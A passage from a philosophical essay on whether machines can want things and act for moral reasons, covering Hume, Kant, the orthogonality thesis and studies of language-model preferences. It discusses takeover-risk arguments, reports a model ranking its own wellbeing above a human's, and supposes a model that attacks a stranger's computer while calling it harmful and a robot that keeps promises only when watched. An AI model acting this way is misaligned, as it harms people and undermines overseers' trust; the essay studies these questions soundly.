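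Hume would answer that she had a calm desire. Some desires, he says, are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". That explains why she didn't notice the desire, but not why we should think she had one. Michael Smith gave a better answer in 1987, using direction of fit. The woman's goal was to make the visit, and having a goal means being in a state that disposes one to change the world to fit the goal. Beliefs tend to change to fit the world instead, so the state that moved her can't have been just a belief.

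Smith's opponents reply that a single mental state might have both directions of fit, so that the woman's belief that she ought to visit is partly a disposition to visit. But if she became severely depressed, she might believe this as firmly as ever and feel no inclination to go. One could answer that depression blocks the motive that such a belief normally provides, and I know of no case that settles the question.

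Still, the example shows that a moral belief doesn't guarantee a motive, which matters more for machines than whether such beliefs sometimes supply one.

### What a machine would need in order to want something

On a *functional* account, a desire is any state that combines with beliefs to lead an agent to bring something about. Bostrom (2012) similarly suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with how it makes decisions. If the care robot had the sentence "keep your promises" in a file that it never consulted, the sentence would not be a desire. But if some state made the robot charge its battery before seven, put off the mopping, and look for the daughter's new number when the old one failed, that state would, on this account, be a desire to reach her, whether or not the robot felt anything.

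On a *pleasure-based* account, wanting something involves enjoying the prospect of it or suffering at its loss. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagines creatures rooted to the ground who hope for sunshine and are disappointed when it rains, but who can't act and have no disposition to try. They seem to have desires, although they lack the disposition to act that the functional account requires. If feeling is what matters, a machine without feelings has no desires, even if it persistently pursues a goal.

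Hume can be read as supporting both accounts. In the *Treatise* he says that desire arises from the prospect of pleasure or pain. His later remarks about hunger imply that some desires come before the pleasure of satisfying them, so pleasure can't be the source of every desire. This doesn't show that a machine without feelings could have desires, because hunger is itself a feeling. But the Humean theory of motivation is about what moves an agent, and the functional account is enough to explain that. Feeling matters more to whether a machine would be worse off if its desires were thwarted.

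### Do language models have stable preferences?

The functional account can be tested. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

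P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer the model is to having consistent preferences.

Larger models were more consistent. A model answering at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all triplets of outcomes, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

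Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated exchange rates from the fitted utilities and found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody had designed these preferences, and the model's answers might contradict them if it were asked directly. The second result shows only how GPT-4o ranks sentences that mention its wellbeing, not that it has any.

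If a model always picks the first option, the method's averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between the outcomes, when it may not be comparing them. Consistency on one kind of question also may not extend to others. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested the dollar values that models assign when they judge what a user would like, and found that these values don't fit one stable utility. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences.

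A Humean would care more about whether these rankings motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

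| Difference between the prompts | How often the panel preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they ranked high than for outcomes they ranked low. The results for pleas and flattery show that the models could write better and that the panel could detect the improvement. In the last row, the models did worse work when success would serve a harmful cause, so consequences do sometimes affect their work. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

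The models may still want things. A good surgeon doesn't operate more carefully on patients from a favourite country, and a model might likewise do its usual work whatever the prize. It might also not believe that the sponsor is real. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. So the rankings seem to predict what a model chooses or recommends better than how hard it works. None of the seven models was among the strongest now available, and those may differ. But a consistent ranking is clearly not enough to show that a machine has desires in the functional sense.

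### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If so, a machine with goals would not necessarily adopt better ones as it became more intelligent. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom says "almost" because there are some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, for example, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

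Hume's theory supports the thesis by answering an obvious objection to it, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is good and that this discovery would move it. If beliefs alone never motivate, it could make the discovery and carry on counting sand. But Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

- The machine might have other desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivated it to do.
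- It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Its workings might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires, and it could still steer towards any given outcome.

Bostrom also makes the thesis easier to defend by using "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be brilliant at getting what he wants. So the thesis is compatible with the view that a fully rational agent would have good ends. It implies only that an agent can be very capable without being fully rational in that sense.

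A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) adds that people might build superintelligent machines to make paperclips, fight wars or comfort the lonely, and that it would be odd to expect them all to want the same things. This is persuasive about which minds are possible, but it shows much less about which ones people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some writers of defending the modest claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and then arguing as if they had shown hostile AI to be likely. Bostrom's paper doesn't make that inference, and he notes that the thesis leaves open how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal.

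### Müller and Cannon's objection

The thesis is a premise in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

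They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes meaning between them, which would make the argument invalid. In the first premise it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities raised to a higher level. In the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

Müller and Cannon also argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't save the argument. If both premises concern general intelligence, the second seems false to them, because humans can reflect on their goals and a superior intellect should be able to as well. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first is doubtful, because a chess program that stays within the game threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody unplugs it. But if it can do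 that, they see no reason why it couldn't also think about whether winning at chess is important, just as an adult playing a small child may decide to lose. They object that in the standard argument, a super-powerful Go program can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but can't work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could certainly consider whether keeping promises is "better". But for an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "better" means winning more games, and by that standard keeping promises is not better, other things being equal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could likewise consider caring about ecosystems instead, but its only criterion for choosing between the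 goals would be the number of paperclips. It would usually keep its goal, although a stronger machine might bribe it to change by offering it a huge number of paperclips.

This reply is partly convincing. It seems wrong that "better" must mean "better for my goal". The program could understand what people mean when they say that keeping promises is better. But it could understand this and not care, and the argument for risk requires only that. Häggström admits that morality might change the machine's mind, but only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Hume denied the last of these claims, and philosophers disagree about all three.

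Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that humans revise their goals because they are confused about what they want. Hume's theory allows a kinder explanation, which is that people have many desires and can use some to criticise others, as when a man gives up gambling because he loves his children. An agent with a single desire has no other desire to weigh against it. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had preferences about parrots, elections and property law, so in this respect they look more like the gambler than the paperclip machine. That makes them more likely to revise their goals, though the revisions might not be improvements.

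The argument also works with a weaker second premise, that a *generally* intelligent machine might reflect on a harmful goal and keep it. "Intelligence" then has the same meaning throughout, and the conclusion still follows, since it is only that there is a risk. Müller and Cannon are right that moving from instrumental to general intelligence requires further argument. But they would have to show that reflection reliably leads to good goals, and the fact that people sometimes improve their goals by reflecting does not show this.

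### If Hume is wrong about superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that the old dispute between Hume and Kant could have enormous practical consequences for artificial intelligence. If Hume is right, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is, so a great deal depends on the values its designers give it. If Kant is right that reason itself gives the moral law, and greater intelligence brings greater rationality of this kind, then an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality.

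That would be only partly good news. Chalmers noted that a system which rejected irrational values might reject the ones we had carefully given it, which would make its values harder to control. Intelligence also might not bring Kantian rationality, since Kant may have meant a special kind that already includes morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain. He observed that discussions of AI tend to assume a Humean design, in which goals are separate from the reasoning that serves them, and that it isn't obvious that every AI will have one. Developers of language models, for example, don't write the models' goals in a separate part of the program.

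### The promised call and what the robot wants

On Hume's view, the role of reason ends once the robot knows the facts of the case, and what it does next depends on what it wants. A robot that cares only about chores makes no mistake in reasoning by skipping the call, and neither does one that phones because it cares about the patient. The robot would be unreasonable, though only in Hume's loose sense, if, for example, it wanted the two women to stay in touch but skipped the call because it wrongly believed that the daughter was about to visit.

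Hume thought promises pose a special problem because, as he explains in *Of the obligation of promises*, we have no natural inclination to keep them apart from a sense of duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* lists kindness and benevolence, by contrast, among the virtues he considered natural. People invented promising so that they could rely on one another, and anyone who makes a promise accepts that they will lose others' trust if they break it. Self-interest is therefore the original motive, and moral feeling comes later. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explains that in a large society most people will never learn that you broke your word, so education and sympathy with the public interest have to supply the motive instead. A robot that has promised to phone someone is in the same position if most people would never learn that it hadn't. It will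 phone if its training has given it something like an aversion to breaking its word, and if not, an argument won't help. Hume admitted that an argument wouldn't help with the "sensible knave" in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, who is honest except when cheating is safe and profitable.

Skipping the call could still be wrong. For Hume, an action can be blameworthy without being unreasonable, and anyone who sympathised with the patient would disapprove of a robot that let her down. A moral agent may need rationality in his sense to find out what its actions will do, but such rationality is far from sufficient. Hume also says that people who utter the words of a promise without knowing what they mean, and without intending to bind themselves, are not bound. If the robot neither understands the words nor intends to bind itself, it has no promise to break, and the patient's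 complaint is against whoever let her rely on it.

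## Rationality as responding to reasons

Hume thought that a fact gives us no motive to act unless we already want something, but many philosophers think that facts can count in favour of an action regardless of what we want. On this second view, the patient's reliance on the evening call is a reason for the robot to make it, even if the robot cares only about chores. A rational agent, in this sense, recognises such reasons and acts on them. This is Stenseke's third sense of "rational", and it seems closest to the knowledge of right and wrong that we expect of responsible people.

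### Kinds of reason

Suppose the robot misses a call, and the daughter rushes to the hospital because she thinks her mother has had a stroke. Her mother is well but lonely, and would love a visit. Philosophers use "reason" for several things in a case like this:

- A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. The mother's loneliness is a normative reason to visit, though the daughter doesn't know about it.
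- A *motivating reason* is the consideration that the agent acts on. The daughter's is that her mother has had a stroke, which is false.
- An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why the agent acted. Perhaps the daughter has slept for three hours and always expects the worst when she is tired.

The daughter does something she has good reason to do, but she doesn't do it for that reason. An agent acts for the right reason when the consideration it acts on actually favours the action. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly holds that people deserve moral praise for an action only when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

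Every machine has explanatory reasons for what it does. For example, a timer makes the telephone ring because a circuit closes at seven o'clock. It is much harder to say whether a machine can have motivating reasons, and whether these can match the normative reasons.

### Receptivity and reactivity

The best-known account of reasons-responsiveness comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They divide responsiveness into *receptivity*, the capacity to recognise reasons, and *reactivity*, the capacity to act on them. Responsibility requires both, but they demand much more of receptivity. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand. For example, a man who sees that a price of €1,000 would be a reason not to buy a ticket should also see that €2,000 would be. Some of the reasons the agent recognises must also be moral.

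For Fischer and Ravizza, an agent is reactive to reasons if, in at least one possible situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and do otherwise because of it. If they required more, they would have to excuse people who knowingly do wrong. A thief may know that stealing a wallet is wrong and steal it anyway. But if he would have left it alone had a policeman been watching, he can react to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza infer that he could also have reacted to the moral reason, because they think "reactivity is all of a piece".

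It is doubtful that an agent able to act on one reason must also be able to act on others. Alfred Mele describes an agoraphobic man who is too frightened to attend his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run outside if his house caught fire. Running from a fire wouldn't show that he could have gone to the wedding. Similarly, a robot might be able to stop its chores for a fire alarm but not to keep a promise.

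Fischer and Ravizza apply these conditions to the mechanism that actually produces the action (roughly, the way the agent comes to act). A woman who reasons well when awake may not be responsible for what she does while sleepwalking. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which involves coming to see oneself as a fair target of praise and blame. It is hard to say what would count as a robot coming to see itself this way, and its manufacturer can't do this for it.

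### Reflecting on one's reasons

Aristotle's phrase "rational animal" suggests the ability to examine reasons, which is more demanding than responding to them. A dog that wants a sausage goes for it, but a person can notice the same desire and ask whether it is a good reason to take the sausage. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks we need reasons at all because we can step back from our impulses in this way.

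People can act for good reasons that they would reject on reflection. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck sincerely believes that he ought to turn Jim in, and feels guilty when he doesn't. If what moves him is that Jim is a person and a friend, he acts for the right reason, and his reflection only makes this harder. So an agent doesn't need to reflect well to respond to a reason. But it may need to reflect to notice that it has been responding to bad reasons, and a machine that could never do this would depend on others to correct it.

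### Soldiers who act for the wrong reasons

The most influential argument that machines can't act for moral reasons came from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce morality to rules for a machine to follow. Even if somebody could, they argue, a weapon that followed the rules perfectly wouldn't act for the right reasons, because it wouldn't act for any reasons at all. They think that to take something as a reason, an agent needs an attitude such as believing that it counts in favour of acting, and that machines have no such attitudes.

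Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine two soldiers who fight in a just war of self-defence and obey the rules of combat. One is a racist who kills because he hates the enemy's race. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing, but doesn't see the harm he does as a reason not to kill. They expect us to be uneasy about sending either man to war. They explain this unease by arguing that anyone who makes decisions about life and death must make them for the right reasons, which autonomous weapons can't do.

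In the original passage, which Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the sociopath spares civilians and uses no more force than the rules permit. But Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes him as killing "indiscriminately". The example depends on his restraint, because if he killed indiscriminately, we could object to his victims' deaths without considering his reasons.

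Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only a *pro tanto* reason against using autonomous weapons, one that always has some weight but that other reasons can outweigh. They even accept that this reason would count against a landmine that could tell soldiers from children but not against an ordinary landmine, which makes no decisions. They would still consider the smarter mine better at sparing civilians.

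How much weight the reason has therefore matters a great deal. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that does not act for moral reasons but selects the wrong target only 5% of the time. In a thousand attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. Anyone who preferred the soldier would have to think his better reasons outweighed 150 additional wrongful attacks.

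Real soldiers also don't always have good reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who are only likely to act for the right one. This reply works well against the comparison with the racist, because a weapon has no hatred, but less well against the comparison with the sociopath, who has no bad reasons either. Perhaps the sociopath worries us because nothing in him would resist an order to shoot prisoners. That is a good reason to worry about a weapon too, but it concerns what the weapon would do under other orders, which engineers could test.

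Dombrovszki objects that just war theory traditionally requires right intentions of those who start a war, not of every soldier in every act. He also points out that a driverless car may have to decide whom to hit in an accident, and that it doesn't act for moral reasons any more than a weapon does. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had hoped to find an objection that spared such cars. One could reply that nobody builds cars to kill people, which is a different objection because it doesn't depend on what reasons the machine can have.

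Madock tries to reduce the argument to absurdity by imagining a war in which only machines fight and no human suffers. Such a war must be permissible, Madock argues, even though the machines wouldn't act for the right reasons. This objection fails because the argument concerns decisions about human life and death, which machines that destroy only one another don't make. Madock also remarks that machines do have reasons for their decisions, though these aren't humanlike and we may struggle to find them. If this means only that something explains each decision, the timer has reasons too, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept Madock's remark.

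### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines can't respond to moral reasons because they can't feel. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary being that behaves exactly as we do but has no experiences. Véliz argues that such a being could not be a moral agent. She thinks algorithms are similar, though so far they duplicate only some of what we do. On her account, a being must feel to value anything, and must value something to act for moral reasons.

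When a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry the bags, the person's struggle is, for Véliz, an instruction and not a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms feel like. She also imagines asking a zombie to get off your foot because it hurts. She doubts that a zombie that has never felt pain is responding to that reason when it steps back.

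Some of Véliz's contrasts between people and algorithms are out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that one can only program it. People now often change a language model's answer by pointing out a consideration it left out. But this doesn't refute her main argument, because she would say that the model processes the new consideration without caring about it.

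The foot example is less convincing than it first appears, since people born unable to feel physical pain can still step off your foot because it hurts you. Véliz can reply that she requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, which these people have from grief and disappointment. But she must then explain why responding to someone's suffering requires having suffered in some way, though not in the same way. She says that such experience lets us imagine how our actions would affect others and moves us to act accordingly. This describes how people usually come to respond to reasons, but a machine might do so in some other way.

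Véliz also worries that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and deploy them escape blame. This is a serious danger, but it has no bearing on whether a machine can respond to reasons. We can also blame more than one party. If an employee defrauds a customer on a manager's orders, the employee's guilt does not excuse the manager.

### Semler's three capacities

Semler, whose doctoral thesis Véliz supervised, disagrees with her about consciousness. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities:

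- *Sensitivity* is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation.
- *Recognising reasons as reasons* means treating those features as counting for or against an action.
- *Regulative control* is the ability to weigh reasons and change one's decision accordingly, so that one would have acted differently if the reasons had been different.

In her example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would injure nobody. He is sensitive if he notices that the injury matters morally. He recognises a reason if he counts the injury against the quick way, and he has control if this can make him take the slower one. Someone can have one of these capacities and lack another. For example, a man may know that causing pain is a reason not to act but be bad at telling from people's faces that they are in pain.

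The name of Semler's third capacity can mislead because Fischer and Ravizza use "regulative control" for the power to do otherwise, which they think responsibility doesn't require. Her third capacity is close to what they call reactivity, and her first two together make up what they call receptivity.

Semler argues that recognizing a reason, weighing it and acting on it don't require consciousness. A being could learn from a description that someone is in pain, or work it out from knowing what pain does to the body. It could treat the pain as a reason by giving it weight when comparing actions, then act on the result without feeling pulled to do so. People sometimes decide this way too, when they set their feelings aside to be fair. Semler thinks we wouldn't conclude that a woman was unresponsive to reasons if we found out that her feelings had played no part in a series of sensible moral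 decisions she had made.

This last example is weaker than it seems, because the woman has felt pain and sympathy in the past and may have learned from them what to count as a reason. Semler admits that nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Still, her argument shows that Véliz needs to explain what feeling adds once an agent can notice, weigh and act on the right considerations. Feeling may add something to responsibility, because some philosophers, whom Semler doesn't expect to convince, hold that blame makes sense only between beings with emotions.

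In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems do not respond to moral reasons, and that they don't even act intentionally because they have no mental states. She also argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to such systems even if they decide reliably, since this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. Her position is close in practice to that of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, though she thinks future machines could in principle do better.

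### A robot that learns reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, designed a machine with counterparts to all of Semler's capacities. They started from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. They call this a form of "implemented instrumental rationality". They then added a part that handles normative reasons.

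Their example is a robot that has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless somebody helps. If the robot walks into a person on the bridge, it pushes them in. The robot begins with no moral rules and goes through the following steps:

1. It receives a description of its surroundings, with labels for the morally relevant facts, such as "someone is on the bridge" and "someone is drowning".
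2. It looks up which of its rules these facts trigger. Suppose it has already learned to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning.
3. It checks whether a single next move can satisfy every triggered rule. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person, no move can. The robot then follows the rule with the higher priority, or chooses at random if it hasn't learned a priority.
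4. It rules out every move that conflicts with the chosen rule. If it has chosen to wait, it may not step onto the bridge.
5. It picks one of the remaining moves according to what it has learned about rewards.
6. If the move was wrong, a "moral judge", who may be a person, tells it what it should have done and why, for example "you should have rescued him because he was drowning".
7. It adds this rule if it didn't have it, and ranks it above the rules it has just followed.

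The next time the robot faces the same dilemma, it rescues the drowning person. Its rules come from the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, in which a rule applies by default but gives way to a conflicting rule of higher priority. The robot can therefore keep the rule about waiting after learning that a rescue matters more, which makes it more flexible than a simple ban on pushing people would.

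People can easily give this feedback because they often say both what someone did wrong and why. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers should want the robots to respond appropriately to blame. A follow-up to the bridge design, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), explains that the correction applies to every future situation with the same morally relevant facts.

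The limitation is in the words "the same morally relevant facts", because the robot is given a label for drowning rather than discovering that drowning matters. Baum and colleagues also assume that it is told from the start which moves count as part of a rescue. If someone were choking on the shore and no label existed for choking, the robot would walk past with its package. It also cannot tell a good judge from a bad one. A racist judge could teach it to rescue only some people, and it would then act on the reasons it had learned even though they conflict with the reasons there actually are. Baum and colleagues draw this distinction, and claim that the robot's actions are justified only on the assumption that it learns good reasons.

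The bridge robot tests Semler's account. It identifies moral features, counts them for and against actions, and changes its behaviour accordingly, yet it would be strange to call it a moral agent. Semler can agree, because she also requires moral concepts and moral understanding. Her test for understanding is a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including two that the bridge robot lacks: explaining in one's own words why something is wrong, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case. So the three capacities come in degrees, and a machine can have all of them in a simple form while being far from responsible for what it does.

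### What moral tests of language models measure

Language models don't need labels and can discuss choking as easily as drowning. Most moral tests of these models concern receptivity. May's surprise-party test, for example, checks whether a model can distinguish reasons from irrelevant facts. The models that did worse than people in *Discerning What Matters* were weak in what Semler calls sensitivity.

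The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer when it shouldn't. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could reverse the advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to break a promise and when asked whether to keep it. Such a pattern of answers doesn't show that the model recognises reasons. Newer models may do better.

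Even a perfect score on such tests would not show whether a model is reactive to moral reasons, because the model only has to say what somebody should do. To test reactivity, researchers have to give the model a task and see whether a moral reason changes what it does.

### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

In one possible experiment, researchers give a language model a task that it can finish fastest by attacking somebody's computer. In half of the runs, they tell the model that the computer belongs to a real person uninvolved in the test.

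Suppose the model attacks just as often in those runs as in the others. Yet when the researchers ask it about such an attack in a separate conversation, it answers that the attack would be harmful.

A model that can identify the reason against attacking, but whose choice to attack isn't affected by that reason, would seem to be receptive to reasons without being reactive to them. This gap would be more informative than a low score on a moral test, because ignorance wouldn't explain it.

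But the model gives its moral answer in one setting and attacks in another. Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism behind the action be receptive, and the process that answers the question may not be at work during the attack. If the model never considers the harm while pursuing its task, the failure is in receptivity after all. People have similar lapses, as when a driver who would condemn speeding in conversation doesn't think about it when late for work. Alternatively, the model may not believe what the researchers tell it about the target, in which case it might recognise the reason against attacking real people but think that it doesn't apply.

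Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model about the harm just before it attacks. If it then stopped, it probably had not considered the harm earlier. If it acknowledged that the victim was real and the harm serious but attacked anyway, the case that it lacks reactivity would be much stronger.

Even then, the result would not show that the model lacked reactivity altogether by Fischer and Ravizza's standard. They require only some situation in which it would hold back because of a sufficient reason, and this experiment varies just one reason. Like their thief, the model might ignore one reason, here the harm to a stranger, but stop for another. If it also met all their other conditions, its attack would count as wrongdoing and not as evidence that it was incapable of moral agency. Mele's agoraphobic suggests the stricter requirement that the model be able to react to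 *this kind* of reason. To test this, researchers would have to vary the severity of the harm and see whether the model ever held back. They would also have to rule out that it held back only because it suspected it was being tested.

### The promised call and the reason to make it

The promise and the patient's reliance on it are normative reasons to phone the daughter. The unfinished chores are a reason to skip the call, but a weaker one, assuming none are urgent. The fact that nobody would find out removes one reason to call, the risk of getting caught, but it doesn't weaken the other reasons or give the robot a reason to skip the call. A robot that responds to reasons should therefore make the call.

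This verdict is firmer than any the earlier senses of "rational" could support, because those depended on the robot's preferences, interests, goals or desires. But it rests on a judgement about which reasons there are, as well as on the definition of reasons-responsiveness. A follower of Hume could object that a promise gives someone a reason only if keeping it would serve something they want. Most people, though, would find it odd to say that the robot has no reason to keep its promise to the patient just because it doesn't care about her.

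One completed call doesn't show that the robot responded to the promise. We would have to change the circumstances and compare it with other machines:

| Circumstances | Timer | Robot that only avoids getting caught | Robot that responds to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks a log of calls | Calls | Calls | Calls |
| Nobody would find out | Calls | Skips the call | Calls |
| The patient says there is no need to call tonight | Calls | Skips the call | Skips the call |
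| Another patient has fallen and needs help | Calls | Deals with whichever lapse someone would notice | Helps first and calls later |

Gauthier's constrained maximiser might also call when nobody would find out, but it would be responding to the patient's usefulness. The bridge robot could pass every row if a judge had taught it the right rules and somebody had labelled the facts. But if it had not yet learned to keep promises, it would not learn to do so tonight, because the judge would never hear about the missed call.

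A language model in charge of the robot could very likely explain why it ought to phone. But this would be weak evidence that it would phone, because recognising a reason and acting on it are different capacities. Better evidence would be whether it phoned when it had strong reason to believe nobody would check.

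## Kant's view that reason gives the moral law

A robot that responds to reasons makes the promised call, provided that a promise really is a reason to act. A follower of Hume may doubt that it is. Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could remove this doubt. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that a moral law binds every being that can reason about what to do, whatever that being wants. If he was right, the law would also bind a machine that could reason in this way, and Chalmers's suggestion that more intelligent machines might be more moral would be worth taking seriously.

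### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Kant writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law. A plate falls according to the law of gravity, whereas someone who keeps promises on principle knows the principle and acts on it. Kant calls this ability the will and identifies it with practical reason.

A perfectly rational being would always do what reason requires and would never experience it as a demand. People have desires that conflict with reason, so for them its requirements are imperatives, things they *ought* to do. A *hypothetical imperative* depends on an end, as in "start early if you want to finish your chores", and you can escape it by giving up the end. A *categorical imperative*, such as "keep your promises", has no such condition. Instrumental rationality involves only hypothetical imperatives.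 Kant claims that there are also categorical ones, and that they come from reason.

Kant held that all categorical imperatives derive from a single one, which he formulated in several ways. The version that looks easiest to turn into a program is the Formula of Universal Law, which says to act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a law for everybody. A *maxim* is the principle an agent understands itself to be acting on. A full statement of a maxim includes the circumstances, the act and the goal, as in "when I am short of money, I will borrow from a friend to pay the rent". Two shopkeepers who both give the right change act on different maxims if one wants to be honest and the other wants to keep customers.

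### Two meanings of autonomy

Kant thinks that a moral law imposed on us by somebody else would move only those who feared the penalties or wanted the rewards, so it would be hypothetical. A law can be categorical only if we give it to ourselves, which he calls *autonomy*. On the interpretation that Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker adopt in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022), we are the source of the law's authority over us, but we don't decide what it requires.

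When engineers call a self-driving car autonomous, they mean only that it works without supervision. Benossi and Bernecker add that AI researchers call a robot autonomous when it can learn from its own perceptions and doesn't depend entirely on the knowledge it started with.

Benossi and Bernecker conclude that robots can't have Kantian autonomy, because the moral law would come from what Kant calls an "alien hand" whether engineers build it into a robot or the robot learns it from data. But children learn morality from other people too, and we don't think this prevents them from becoming autonomous adults. Their autonomy depends on whether they can later examine what they learned and hold themselves to it. Perhaps no machine could do this, but getting its rules from others doesn't prove that it couldn't.

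### The universal law test

Kant's best-known example is a person who borrows money with a promise to repay it that he doesn't intend to keep. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns a similar case into a logical proof. Karli wants to travel and is thinking of borrowing money from her friend Jan, whom she won't repay. The test goes as follows:

1. *State the maxim.* "I will make Jan a false promise to repay her, in order to get money for travel."
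2. *Universalise it.* Everyone who wants money for travel makes somebody a false promise to repay.
3. *Add the relevant facts.* Somebody besides Karli wants money for travel. A promise to repay gets you money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
4. *Put Karli in that world.* Others there make false promises, so Jan doesn't believe hers and Karli gets no money.
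5. *Look for a contradiction.* In acting on her maxim, Karli treats the promise as a way to get money. In willing the universal law, she wills a world where it isn't one. She can't consistently will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The test is whether Karli can will that everyone do what she is doing without defeating her own purpose. It doesn't depend on whether she would like to live in a world where everyone did this, or on whether her lie would bring that world about.

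Christine Korsgaard defends this *practical* reading of the contradiction. On the *logical* reading, the contradiction is that nobody could make a false promise in a world where promising had died out. This reading has difficulty with murder, which remains possible however many people commit it. The practical reading handles murder better, because someone who kills a rival for a job wants to hold the job securely, and couldn't if everyone killed their rivals. On a third, *teleological* reading, the contradiction is a conflict with purposes that rational beings supposedly have by nature.

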